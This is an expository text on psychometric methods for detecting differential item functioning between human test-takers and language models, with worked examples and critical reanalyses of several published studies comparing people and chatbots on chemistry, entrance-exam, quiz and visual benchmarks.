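The analyst could avoid artificial DIF by using only fair items as anchors, but finding them requires knowing which items have DIF. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, set out the problem in a 2PL model with one extra term per item:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = a_j\theta + d_j + \gamma_j x$$

Here *d* is the item's easiness, *x* is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group, and γ is the item's DIF. Adding any number *c* to the focal group's mean ability and subtracting *ac* from every item's γ leaves the predictions unchanged. The answers therefore determine how much items differ in DIF, but not which items have none.

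Chen and colleagues choose the version in which the absolute values of γ have the smallest sum. In the Rasch model this amounts to subtracting the median difference between the groups instead of the mean. The following table shows the results of both methods for six items, some of which are 1.8 logits harder for models.

| Items with DIF | Mean subtracted: DIF items | Mean subtracted: fair items | Median subtracted: DIF items | Median subtracted: fair items |
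| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of six | 1.5 | −0.3 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Two of six | 1.2 | −0.6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Four of six | 0.6 | −1.2 | 0 | −1.8 |

The median gives the right answer as long as more than half of the items are fair. When discriminations vary by up to a factor of two, Chen and colleagues can guarantee this only if more than two thirds are fair, though fewer are enough if the DIF goes in both directions. In the last row, four of the six items have DIF, so the median makes those four look fair and the two fair ones look 1.8 logits easier for models.

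No method can identify the fair items from the answers alone. A test with four items that are 1.8 logits harder for models and two fair items would produce the same data if the four were fair, the two were 1.8 logits easier for models, and the models were 1.8 logits less able. A method can search for the largest set of items that show the same difference in difficulty between the groups, but it has to assume that those items are the fair ones.

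That assumption is reasonable for an exam that a testing organisation has already reviewed for fairness between men and women. Nobody has reviewed tests in the same way for fairness between people and language models, and the low correlations that Li and colleagues found between human and model difficulties suggest that many items differ. An analyst can choose anchors on outside grounds, such as experts' judgement that an item requires only the intended skill, and check whether the results hold with different anchors. The analyst can also avoid anchors by making only relative claims, such as that item C is 1.8 logits harder for models *relative to item A*, because the truth of these claims does not depend on which items are fair.

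### Purification and its limits

The most common response to doubtful anchors is *purification*. The analyst tests every item using all the items as anchors, removes from the matching score those that show DIF, and tests every item again. The two-step version stops there, and the iterative version continues until the same items show DIF twice in a row. *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* (Henninger, Debelak and Strobl, 2022) recommends purification because earlier studies found that it detects more of the items with DIF. The advantage of the iterative version was largest when many items had DIF.

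Purification works when one of six items has DIF. That item appears to differ by 1.5 logits and the others by 0.3, so the analyst removes it, and the other five then show no difference. When four of the six items have DIF, the two fair items appear to differ most, by 1.2 logits. If the analyst removes the item with the largest difference each time, they remove both fair items and keep the four items with DIF as anchors.

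Purification can fail in less extreme cases too. One procedure in *Anchor Point Selection* tests each item against all the others and keeps the four with the smallest DIF statistics as anchors. This procedure produces far too many false alarms when the DIF mostly favours one group. In simulations in *Using restricted factor analysis to select anchor items*, an iterative procedure left the most contaminated sets of anchors in most conditions. Keeping only the 20% of items with the least sign of DIF as anchors usually worked best. Chen and colleagues add that *p*-values calculated after purification can be misleading, because the calculation doesn't account for uncertainty about which items should have been anchors.

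### Testing each item

The *Mantel–Haenszel* method compares people's and models' odds of success on an item within each ability band, then combines the results across bands.

| Ability band | People right | People wrong | Models right | Models wrong | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 30 | 30 | 4 | 8 | 2.00 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 2.67 |

In the low band, the odds of success are 30 to 30 for people and 4 to 8 for models, so people's odds are twice as high. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is a weighted average over the bands:

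$$\alpha_{MH} = \frac{\sum_j A_j D_j / T_j}{\sum_j B_j C_j / T_j}$$

In band *j*, *A* is the number of people who got the item right, *B* is the number who got it wrong, *C* and *D* are the same counts for models, and *T* is the number of respondents. The numerator is 30 × 8/72 + 80 × 8/120, or 8.67, and the denominator is 30 × 4/72 + 20 × 12/120, or 3.67. Their ratio is 2.36, so a person's odds of success are 2.36 times those of a model of similar ability.

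The method needs only arithmetic and copes with small samples. However, it gives one number for all abilities, so it can miss non-uniform DIF.

*Logistic regression* can detect both kinds. It predicts success on the item from the matching score *S*, the group *G* (0 for people and 1 for models) and the product of the two, which statisticians call an *interaction term*:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 (S \times G)$$

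The coefficient β₂ measures uniform DIF, and β₃ measures how the gap between people and models changes with the score. Suppose *S* is the number of points above the average score, β₀ is 0, β₁ is 0.3, β₂ is −0.5 and β₃ is 0.2. At the average score, people have a 50% chance of success and models have a 38% chance. Five points above it, people have an 82% chance and models have an 88% chance. The chances are equal at 2.5 points above the average, and models have the higher chance beyond that. To test for DIF, the analyst fits the regression with only the score, then adds the group, then adds the interaction, and checks whether each addition improves the fit by more than chance would.

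The third method compares *linked difficulties*. Once the anchors have put both sets of difficulties on one scale, the analyst subtracts people's from models' and divides by the standard error of the difference:

$$z = \frac{b_{\text{models}} - b_{\text{people}}}{\sqrt{SE_{\text{models}}^2 + SE_{\text{people}}^2}}$$

Most of the uncertainty in the difference usually comes from the models' standard error. With 1,000 people and 12 independent models, the difficulty of a medium-difficulty item must differ by about 1.1 logits between the groups to be significant at the 5% level. With 100 models, 0.4 logits is enough. Neither figure includes linking error, which affects every item at once.

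Under the Rasch model, this method and Mantel–Haenszel estimate the same quantity. Henninger and colleagues note that, when DIF is uniform, the logarithm of the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio corresponds to the difference between the two groups' item difficulties. The odds ratio of 2.36 therefore means that the item is about 0.86 logits harder for models. If the two methods give very different estimates for an item, the matching, the anchors or the data coding may be wrong.

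### Judging the size of the difference

With enough respondents, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so analysts also classify DIF by its size. The most widely used scheme comes from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops the GRE. The scheme multiplies the logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35 to give a number called delta. Henninger and colleagues describe the rules as follows.

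| Class | Size of delta, ignoring its sign | Significance test | Boundary in logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, negligible | At most 1 | Or not significantly different from 0 | 0.43 |
| B, medium | Everything else | | |
| C, large | At least 1.5 | And significantly larger than 1 | 0.64 |

In the worked example, delta is −2.02, a large difference against models. But its standard error is about 0.97, so its absolute value is not significantly greater than 1. The full rule therefore puts the item in class B. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.05 to 5.3. With 32 models, the estimated odds ratio would have to be about 3 for the item to reach class C.

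*Beyond the Score*, which describes DIF checks on medical board examinations, gives a recommended minimum of 200 respondents in each group. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for class C often misses items with DIF, even in large samples. An item in class A may therefore have substantial DIF when there are few models. Reporting the estimate and its interval is more informative than reporting the class letter.

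### Correcting for many tests and running a placebo

Testing 40 fair items at the 5% level produces two false alarms on average. *Checking Equity* recommends the *Benjamini–Hochberg* correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. The analyst sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*k*, the next with 2 × 0.05/*k*, and so on, where *k* is the number of items. The analyst then finds the last *p*-value that is no larger than its limit and flags that item and all those before it.

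With five items and *p*-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The correction flags the first three items. Without it, the fourth would also be flagged. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every *p*-value with 0.01, would flag only the first.

A *placebo test* checks the whole procedure by replacing the models with a random sample of people and repeating the analysis many times. Since both groups now come from the same population, every flagged item is a false alarm. To test the same design, the placebo group should be about as large as the model group, and if the model group contains repeated runs of a few models, the placebo group should contain repetitions too.

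### A direct test on people and chatbots

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to people and language models. They believe they were the first to use DIF analysis on chatbots' test answers. They used two multiple-choice tests, both containing images and formulas. One was a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high-school students took to prepare for their final examination. The other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance examination, which over 4,800 people took.

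The model group consisted of an older and a newer chatbot from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers attached each test as a PDF, asked for a list of final answers, and repeated this 20 times per chatbot, giving 120 runs. They then reduced the larger group to leave one chatbot run for every ten people. The published proportions for chemistry fit 96 chatbot runs, not 120. For example, 0.990 is 95 out of 96, but the closest possible proportion with 120 runs is 0.992 (119 out of 120).

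They measured ability by the number of correct answers on all the other items and removed people whose scores fell in ranges where no chatbot scored. For Mantel–Haenszel, they divided respondents into up to four ability bands and flagged an item if *p* was below 0.05 and the odds ratio was at least 1.5 in either direction. They called the DIF large if the odds ratio was at least 2 in either direction, but left out the significance test that the full ETS rule also requires. For logistic regression, they required *p* below 0.05 for either uniform or non-uniform DIF, and an increase of at least 0.035 in McFadden's R², a measure of how much better a model fits than one with no predictors. The flagging rules do not correct for multiple tests, and the procedure has no purification step.

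| Test | Items | Flagged by Mantel–Haenszel | Flagged by logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 22 | 17 | 10 |
| Entrance examination | 40 | 29 | 10 |

Mantel–Haenszel flagged about three quarters of the items, far too many for an analysis without purification to be reliable. The flagged items were split almost evenly between those harder for one group and those harder for the other, which limits the artificial DIF but doesn't rule it out.

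#### Two methods with opposite directions

Mantel–Haenszel flagged all 20 items that logistic regression flagged, but the paper reports opposite directions for the two methods on every one. The chemistry items show this most clearly, because the paper also gives their raw proportions of correct answers.

| Chemistry item | Students correct | Chatbots correct | Favoured group, Mantel–Haenszel | Favoured group, logistic regression |
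| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 92.1% | 80.2% | Chatbots | Students |
| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | Chatbots | Students |
| 7 | 96.8% | 66.7% | Chatbots | Students |
| 12 | 56.3% | 86.5% | Students | Chatbots |
| 14 | 82.7% | 45.8% | Chatbots | Students |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | Chatbots | Students |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | Students | Chatbots |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | Students | Chatbots |
| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% | Students | Chatbots |
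| 22 | 65.8% | 24.0% | Chatbots | Students |

Zeinfeld and colleagues present items 6 and 7 as examples of what DIF analysis can reveal, because students had higher raw scores on these items but the Mantel–Haenszel method found an advantage for chatbots. Matching on ability can produce such a reversal if one group is much more able than the other. But students averaged 71% on this test and chatbots 76%, so matching should change little. On item 6, it would have to turn the chatbots' deficit of 44 percentage points into an advantage.

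The raw proportions agree with logistic regression on all ten items in the table, but contradict Mantel–Haenszel on all 17 chemistry items that it flagged. Most likely, the researchers swapped the two groups, or read the odds ratio upside down, when recording the Mantel–Haenszel results. This is an inference from the published tables that only a rerun of the analysis could confirm. Such a swap is easy to make. For example, one common function in the statistical language R picks the focal group by alphabetical order, according to the textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning*. Zeinfeld and colleagues used a different function, so the cause may have been something else.

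If the directions were swapped, the two methods agree on which group each of the 20 items favours and differ only in how many items they flag. The paper treats the disagreement about direction as a reason to distrust Mantel–Haenszel. Its example is chemistry item 1, which it says the two methods flagged in opposite directions, but item 1 is not on its list of items flagged by logistic regression.

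#### What the placebo test showed

For each test, Zeinfeld and colleagues created 50 placebo datasets in which 60 randomly chosen people took the chatbots' place. On the entrance examination, logistic regression flagged no items in any dataset, while Mantel–Haenszel flagged many items in one or two datasets and a few items in four or five. They concluded that Mantel–Haenszel was too noisy to use alone and that logistic regression was far more stable.

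The published counts are less concerning for Mantel–Haenszel. On the entrance examination, they add up to 67 false alarms in 2,000 tests, or 3.4%, which is below the 5% that a significance level of 0.05 allows. On the chemistry test, Mantel–Haenszel's rate was between 2% and 3%, while logistic regression's was about 3% to 4%. Most of logistic regression's false alarms came from items 5, 9 and 10, each of which it flagged in 8 to 11 of the 50 datasets.

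Zeinfeld and colleagues traced these false alarms to items on which success was only weakly correlated with students' scores on the rest of the test. The correlations were 0.11, 0.08 and 0.04 for items 5, 9 and 10. They therefore recommend using logistic regression only on items where this correlation is at least 0.20, which would exclude item 5 from the ten flagged chemistry items. The R² threshold may also have contributed. McFadden's R² divides the improvement in fit by the misfit of a model without predictors. That misfit is small for an item that over 90% of respondents answer correctly, so a chance difference can more easily reach the threshold of 0.035.

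The larger problem is that the placebo group contained 60 different people, while the chatbot group contained many runs of six chatbots. If two runs of the same chatbot have a correlation of 0.8 on an item, 96 runs carry about as much information as seven independent respondents. The true standard errors would then be about 3.6 times those calculated by treating every run as independent. The placebo test could not detect this because its respondents were independent. A placebo test closer to the chatbot data would draw six people at random, copy each one's answers 16 times with a few random changes, and count how many items the analysis flags.

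On item 12, chatbots answered correctly in 86.5% of runs and students 56.3% of the time. If each chatbot always gave the same answer, that would mean about five of the six were right. Six randomly chosen students would include at least five with the right answer about 18% of the time, so the gap could be due to chance. The gaps on items 6 and 7 are harder to explain by chance, even if the chatbots count as only six respondents.

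Clustering also affects the non-uniform DIF, which accounts for seven of the ten items that logistic regression flagged on the entrance examination. The chatbots' scores had two peaks, one for the three older versions and one for the three newer ones, so a change in the chatbots' advantage between low and high ability is largely a difference between these two groups. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the two peaks may weaken the matching and that the newer chatbots may have seen the questions in training. They report that they also validated the method on the older versions alone.

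#### How experts read the chemistry items

Two chemistry experts separately examined the items that logistic regression had flagged, then discussed their conclusions until they agreed. One of them leads the national team that analyses the final chemistry examinations. If the swap affected only the Mantel–Haenszel results, the experts started with correct information about which group found each item harder.

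They concluded that the items favouring chatbots reward the consistent application of formal rules. Item 12 includes a tempting wrong answer based on the common belief that table salt consists of atoms, and the chatbots correctly treated the salt as a lattice of ions. Item 16 requires tracking the concentration of a solution through repeated changes. Item 17 requires applying conservation of matter to the whole experiment and not just to the piece of metal. Item 19 involves assigning oxidation states and identifying which substance gains electrons.

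The items favouring students seemed to depend more on pictures, implied meanings and long calculations. Items 6 and 7 use diagrams of particles in solution that follow unstated conventions, such as leaving out the water molecules. Item 14 gives the volume of one mole of gas, and respondents have to realise that this figure doesn't apply to the liquids in the reaction before converting volume to moles and then to mass. Item 15 mentions that the volumes were measured under the same conditions, which implies that they are proportional to the numbers of moles.

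These explanations are plausible but weakly tested. The experts knew which group each item favoured before they looked for a reason, and they did not examine unflagged items, which may have the same features. Item 16 also requires several dependent steps, yet chatbots did very well on it, so long calculations alone can't explain their failures on item 14. The experts also suggest that errors from item 14 carry over into item 15. If so, the two items are not fully independent evidence. The published discussion leaves out item 22, where chatbots had their lowest score, 24%. If all six chatbots contributed equally, even the three newer ones together must have failed it in at least half of their runs.

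Experts' explanations of DIF are often inconclusive even when the groups are both made up of people. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 items in American school tests of English and mathematics. Many of the words associated with DIF simply indicated a subtopic the test was meant to cover. A fairer check of the chemistry explanations would be to show experts a mixture of flagged and unflagged items, without the results, and ask them to predict which group each item favours.

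### Differential functioning among models alone

DIF can also occur when every respondent is a language model. Dhar and colleagues tested whether translating an item changes its difficulty relative to the other items. The groups are languages, and the same roughly 100 models answered in each. They compared English with ten other languages on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school mathematics problems, and with six other languages on a multilingual version of MMLU.

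To choose anchors, they ranked the items by Rasch difficulty in each language and took the quarter whose ranks varied least across languages. On MGSM, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test. They used the anchors to put each language on the English scale, calculated how far each remaining item's difficulty had shifted, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

| Benchmark | Tested items with DIF, average | Range across languages | Average shift, all tested items |
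| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34% to 63% | 1.14 logits |
| Multilingual MMLU | 31.8% | 21% to 69% | 1.50 logits |

Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. The percentages exclude the anchors, so the 48.3% on MGSM is about 90 problems, or 36% of all 250.

Dhar and colleagues selected the anchors from the same answers they used for the tests, so some anchors may have stable ranks partly by luck. Very easy and very hard items also have less room to move in a ranking, and their difficulties are the least precisely estimated. An error in the anchors would shift every tested item in a language in the same direction and could make many of them appear to have DIF. The standard errors are also calculated as if the models were independent, although a public leaderboard is likely to include closely related models. The exact percentages are therefore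 uncertain, but shifts averaging more than a logit are too large to dismiss.

The results by subject show that a high correlation between difficulties does not imply little DIF. The science and medical parts of MMLU had more consistent difficulty rankings across languages than the other subjects, but STEM had the highest share of items with DIF, at 45.1%, compared with 23.5% in the humanities. If difficulties are widely spread, an item can shift by a logit without passing many others in the ranking.

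Language can also confound comparisons between models and people. If pupils and models both take a test in Swahili, some items may be harder for the models only because of how they handle the Swahili wording. Giving the same models the English version would help separate this effect from a difference in the skill being tested. If an item is harder for the models than for the pupils in Swahili, but the gap disappears when the models take it in English, the cause is probably the models' command of Swahili or a poor translation.

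## Explaining why particular items diverge

A DIF flag doesn't show why an item is harder for one group than for the other. An analyst can test a suspected cause by changing only the relevant feature of the item and giving both versions to both groups. Suppose models get an algebra problem right 95% of the time and people 60%, and the analyst suspects that the models saw the problem in training. With new numbers in the same problem, the models drop to 80% and the people to 58%. The new version is 1.56 logits harder for models and 0.08 logits harder for people, so about 1.5 logits of the models' advantage depended on the original numbers. People have to answer the new version too, because the new numbers might make the problem harder for everyone.

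### Candidate causes

| Cause | How it produces DIF | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second ability | The item also needs a skill in which the groups differ, such as reading long sentences in a mathematics test | See whether other items that need the skill show DIF in the same direction |
| Image reading | The model misreads a diagram but could solve the problem | Replace the image with a description |
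| Wording | Odd or misleading phrasing throws one group off | Rephrase the item without changing the problem |
| Training exposure | The model remembers the answer | Change names and numbers, or use items written after the model's training |
| Wrong answer key | The group that knows the right answer loses marks | Look at which answer the strongest respondents give |
| Answer format | One group makes better use of the options, or needs to write out its working | Ask an open question, or allow working |
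| Trap for a human misconception | A wrong option tempts people but not models | Replace the tempting option |

Refusals and weak prompts can also make models fail, so the analyst should rule them out before blaming the item's content.

A description of an image can tell the model things it would otherwise have to notice, such as that two lines in a geometry diagram are parallel. Asking the question without the image is also useful. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, points out that models can partly solve some items in other visual benchmarks from the language alone. If a model does just as well without the image, the item isn't testing image reading.

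When an item exploits a common human misconception, people's wrong answers cluster on one option. Suppose 55% of people answer a four-option item correctly, 35% choose one tempting option, and 5% choose each of the others. Among models, 85% answer correctly and 5% choose each wrong option. Replacing the tempting option with an implausible one should then raise people's accuracy a lot and models' accuracy very little. Making this change to the item about table salt would be a fair test of the chemistry experts' explanation.

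### How a missing ability looks like DIF

Suppose a chemistry item depends on two abilities, chemistry (θ₁) and reading diagrams (θ₂). A two-dimensional IRT model gives the item a separate discrimination for each:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - d$$

Here *d* is a single difficulty. Suppose *a*₂ is 0.9, and models are 2 units worse at reading diagrams than people who know the same amount of chemistry. The models' log-odds of success are then 1.8 logits lower (0.9 × 2), and an analyst who matches the groups on chemistry alone will find 1.8 logits of DIF. On an item without a diagram, *a*₂ is 0, so there is no DIF, even though the models are just as bad at reading diagrams. DIF of this kind requires both an item that needs the extra ability and two groups that differ in it.

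The same mechanism can produce non-uniform DIF. If the gap in diagram reading is 2 units among respondents weak at chemistry but 1 unit among strong ones, the DIF shrinks from 1.8 to 0.9 logits as chemistry ability rises.

When the analyst fits both abilities, each item has the same parameters for people and models, but the models have a lower average θ₂. This one gap has to account for the DIF in every diagram item, so the explanation can be tested. An item with an *a*₂ of 0.45, for instance, should show 0.9 logits of DIF. The analyst can add the group term γ from Chen and colleagues' model to each item and check whether it is now close to zero. If a diagram item still has a large γ, something else is making it harder for one group.

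Adding a second ability can also relabel the difference between people and models without explaining it, so the analyst needs evidence for that ability within each group. Among models that are equally good at chemistry, for example, those that fail one diagram item should be more likely to fail the others. This pattern is hard to detect with a dozen models. The test also needs enough items without diagrams to measure chemistry separately.

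### Five abilities in quiz questions

In *Do great minds think alike?*, Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024) applied the multidimensional model CAIMIRA to people and AI systems answering Quizbowl questions. Quizbowl is a trivia game in which each question is a series of clues that become easier. The researchers treated the first clue as one item, the first two clues together as another, and so on, giving 3,042 items.

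Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so the researchers combined 155 players into 20 "agents". Five agents were single players, and the others were groups of 5, 10 or 15 players of similar skill, with five groups of each size. When several members of a group had answered the same question, the majority decided the group's answer. The roughly 70 AI systems ranged from search programs that return Wikipedia passages to GPT-4 Turbo.

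CAIMIRA gives every respondent a skill *s* and every item a difficulty *d* on each of five dimensions. Each item also has a set of relevance weights *r*, which add up to 1:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} r_k (s_k - d_k)$$

Suppose an item has a weight of 0.8 on one dimension and 0.2 on another, with a difficulty of 0 on both. A person with skills of 2 and 0 has an 83% chance of answering correctly, and a model with skills of 0 and 2 has a 60% chance. If the weights were swapped, the person would have the 60% chance and the model the 83% chance. CAIMIRA calculates the weights and difficulties from the item's text, its answer and a Wikipedia summary, so it can also estimate them for items that nobody has answered. The researchers settled on five dimensions because adding more hardly improved the predictions.

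| Dimension | Typical questions | Who did well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abductive recall | Indirect clues, often about fictional characters, that avoid names | People |
| History and events | Connected facts about people, places and events | The largest language models |
| Scientific facts | Concepts from the sciences | People and the largest language models |
| Cultural records | Which author, composer or leader did what | Most respondents, since the facts are well known |
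| Complex semantics | Popular events described in intricate sentences | Search programs at finding the right document |

The labels are the researchers' interpretation. For each dimension, they fitted a logistic regression that used features such as topic, number of clues and similarity to the matching Wikipedia page to predict which items had a relevance weight above 0.6. They chose the name "abductive recall" partly because the questions in that dimension had little similarity to the Wikipedia page and mentioned few names.

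The human advantage on abductive recall probably owes a lot to the groups, because Gor and colleagues also report that GPT-4 Turbo matched individual players on these questions. The scoring also differed, because a player who answered correctly after two clues got credit for all later stages of the question. Later clues couldn't lower that player's score, but they could mislead a system that answered each stage separately. The questions had also been public since 2011, so some models may have seen them in training. The results cover models from 2024 and earlier, so they don't show whether people or models would be stronger today.

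### Regressing the difficulty gap on item features

A simpler approach is to calculate how much harder each item is for models than for people, after linking, and predict this gap from features of the items:

$$b_{\text{models}} - b_{\text{people}} = w_0 + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + e$$

Each *f* is a feature, such as whether the item has a diagram or how many steps it takes, and *e* is the part of the gap that the features don't explain. If items with diagrams have an average gap of 1.3 logits and the others 0.1, a regression with only that feature gives diagrams a weight of 1.2. Items with precisely estimated difficulties should count more.

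The regression has to include unflagged items. Suppose 8 of 10 items flagged as harder for models have diagrams. If 24 of the 30 unflagged items also have diagrams, the rate is 80% in both groups, and there is little evidence that diagrams cause the difference in difficulty. If only 6 of the 30 have them, diagrams are a plausible cause.

This method depends less on the anchors than flagging does. If bad anchors make every item look half a logit too hard for models, *w*₀ rises by half a logit and the other weights stay the same. However, the method needs many items. Twenty-two chemistry items can support one or two features, not ten, and the analyst should choose them before seeing the gaps. The regression also can't separate the effects of features that nearly always occur together. If nearly all the diagram items also require long calculations, the analyst can rewrite a few of them without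 their diagrams to separate the two causes.

### Rating what an item demands

Rating the features of every item by hand is slow for a large benchmark. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues used a language model instead in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; also published in *Nature*, 2026). They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels from 0 to 5 and above, with three example items per level. Eleven cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are *volume*, which reflects how long a competent person would need, and *atypicality*, how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books, in tests or on the internet. A nineteenth scale gives the chance that guessing would fail, such as 75% for a four-option question.

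GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and then agreed on consensus ratings, with which GPT-4o's agreement averaged 0.86. The ratings show that some benchmarks test more than they are supposed to measure. For example, a Chinese civil service examination supposed to measure logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales.

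Zhou and colleagues then estimated the abilities of 15 language models on each scale. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items on which no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding harder items to the benchmark would lower its average score but should hardly change this figure. The figure also does not depend on which other models took the test, unlike an ability from an ordinary IRT calibration.

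Larger models had higher abilities on the knowledge scales. Models trained to reason step by step did better at quantitative and logical reasoning, and also at picking out relevant information and modelling other minds. The result for modelling other minds is based on only about 300 items.

To predict success on new items, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each model on the 19 ratings. They compared these with classifiers that used a numerical summary of the question's words and with a Llama model fine-tuned on the full text. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones.

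| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word summary | Fine-tuned Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

On entirely new benchmarks, the AUC for the demand ratings fell to 0.75, and the AUC for the other two methods fell much more. Using a model's average score as the prediction for every item would give 0.5. The demand ratings therefore capture much of what makes items hard for these models, though less of it on unfamiliar material. GPT-4o, which produced the ratings, was the most predictable of the 15 models. This is probably not because it produced them, since it was also the most predictable under the two methods that did not use the ratings.

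The scales could be the features in a regression on the gap between people and models. This would need human answers to the same items, since the 15 profiles are all of language models. Having people rate some of the items would also be sensible, in case GPT-4o's ratings reflect difficulty for models more than difficulty for people.

### Detecting faulty items

A wrong answer key can produce DIF against the group that more often knows the right answer. Suppose the right answer to a four-option item is C but the key lists B. At a given overall ability, 60% of people and 90% of models choose C, and the rest of each group splits evenly among the other three options. The scorer then marks 13% of the people and 3% of the models correct, and the item looks 1.5 logits harder for models.

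A wrong answer key usually shows up within a single group's data as well. On a four-option item, weak respondents who guess will choose the wrongly keyed option about a quarter of the time, while strong respondents rarely choose it. Success then falls as ability rises, which makes the estimated discrimination negative. In a four-parameter model like the one Land and Bikel used to audit benchmarks, the item can instead get a low ceiling. If most of the strongest people and models also agree on the same "wrong" answer, the key is the first thing to check.

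When an item's answer key is wrong, and models often give the answer it marks as correct but people rarely do, the models may have seen the test and its key in training. A correct answer is much weaker evidence of this, because the model could have worked it out.

Ambiguous items tend to have discriminations near zero. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, give the example of a question asking for a capital of Georgia, which could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. Whether a respondent gets the mark depends on which Georgia they had in mind, and this has little to do with ability. A low discrimination can also result from chance, so an expert should review the item before anyone discards it. The expert should answer the question before seeing the key.

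### Questions meant to be harder for models

*Adversarial* questions are ones that people should answer well and models badly. Sung and colleagues proposed a measure called AdvScore to check whether they do. They fitted one 2PL model to people and language models together, then calculated how likely a typical above-average person and a typical above-average model were to answer each question correctly. The difference between these probabilities is the *margin*, μ. The full score for a question is

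$$\text{AdvScore} = \frac{\mu}{1 + \delta}\,(1 + \kappa)$$

where δ is a penalty for disagreement among the most skilled people and κ is a bonus for questions that discriminate well. The researchers compared three existing datasets with a new one, AdvQA, for which they collected 1,839 answers from 172 people.

| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin μ | Penalty δ | Bonus κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
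| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

AdvQA had the highest AdvScore, partly because the researchers had used that score to reward its question writers. Models did better than people on FM2, a set of claims to fact-check, and on Bamboogle, whose questions require combining two facts.

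AdvScore does not test for DIF, because it uses the same difficulty and discrimination for people and models on each question. If skilled people have higher ability than skilled models, every question with positive discrimination gets a positive margin. For example, if the people have an ability of 1 and the models 0, a question with a discrimination of 1 has a margin of 0.24 at difficulty 0.5 and 0.07 at difficulty 3, even if neither question is harder for models than their ability predicts. The measure is therefore better for comparing whole datasets than for finding questions on which models have a particular weakness.

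The penalty δ is also a poor detector of ambiguity. Its formula uses the spread of the experts' *predicted* chances of success. When a question's discrimination is close to zero, as Sung and colleagues expect for ambiguous questions, the 2PL model predicts nearly the same chance for every expert, so δ is close to zero too. In the table, δ is lowest for the dataset with the smallest discrimination bonus and highest for the two with the largest. Ambiguous questions still get low scores, but only because their margins are close to zero.

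AdvScore showed how quickly adversarial questions can go out of date. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020, but its score fell sharply over the next four years, and FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. Trick wording has also become less effective against models. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 text questions that includes trick questions, has a reported human average of 83.7% from nine participants. The claim that this beat every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, is now crossed out on its website.

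### Visual perception in current models

Models still have trouble with images. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and on average these five models answered all four variants correctly across repeated tries in 85.8% of the groups.

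Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that these included misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Images accompany 316 of the 544 questions (58%), so one would expect most errors to be visual. But if all the perception errors came from those questions, wrong answers were at least 1.9 times as frequent on questions with images as on those without.

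Giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual errors than with errors on text and symbols. This fits the idea that the models misread the image at the start, since reasoning longer from a wrong count of mugs won't correct the count. A more direct test would be to give the models an accurate description of each image and see how many errors remain.

The benchmark can't show how common such weaknesses are, because Kelly and colleagues selected for them. They kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also relied on reviewers to judge whether people would find it easy. The five best models got at least one answer right in every group of four variants, so their failures are mostly lapses in reliability rather than an inability to do the task at all.

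Models fail almost completely at other visual tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 items that involved tasks such as counting separate regions in an image. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, solved nine. It was also one of the five models that Kelly and colleagues used to select their questions, so the difference between the two benchmarks' scores is probably due more to the tasks than to the models' age. Newer models may do better on these items.

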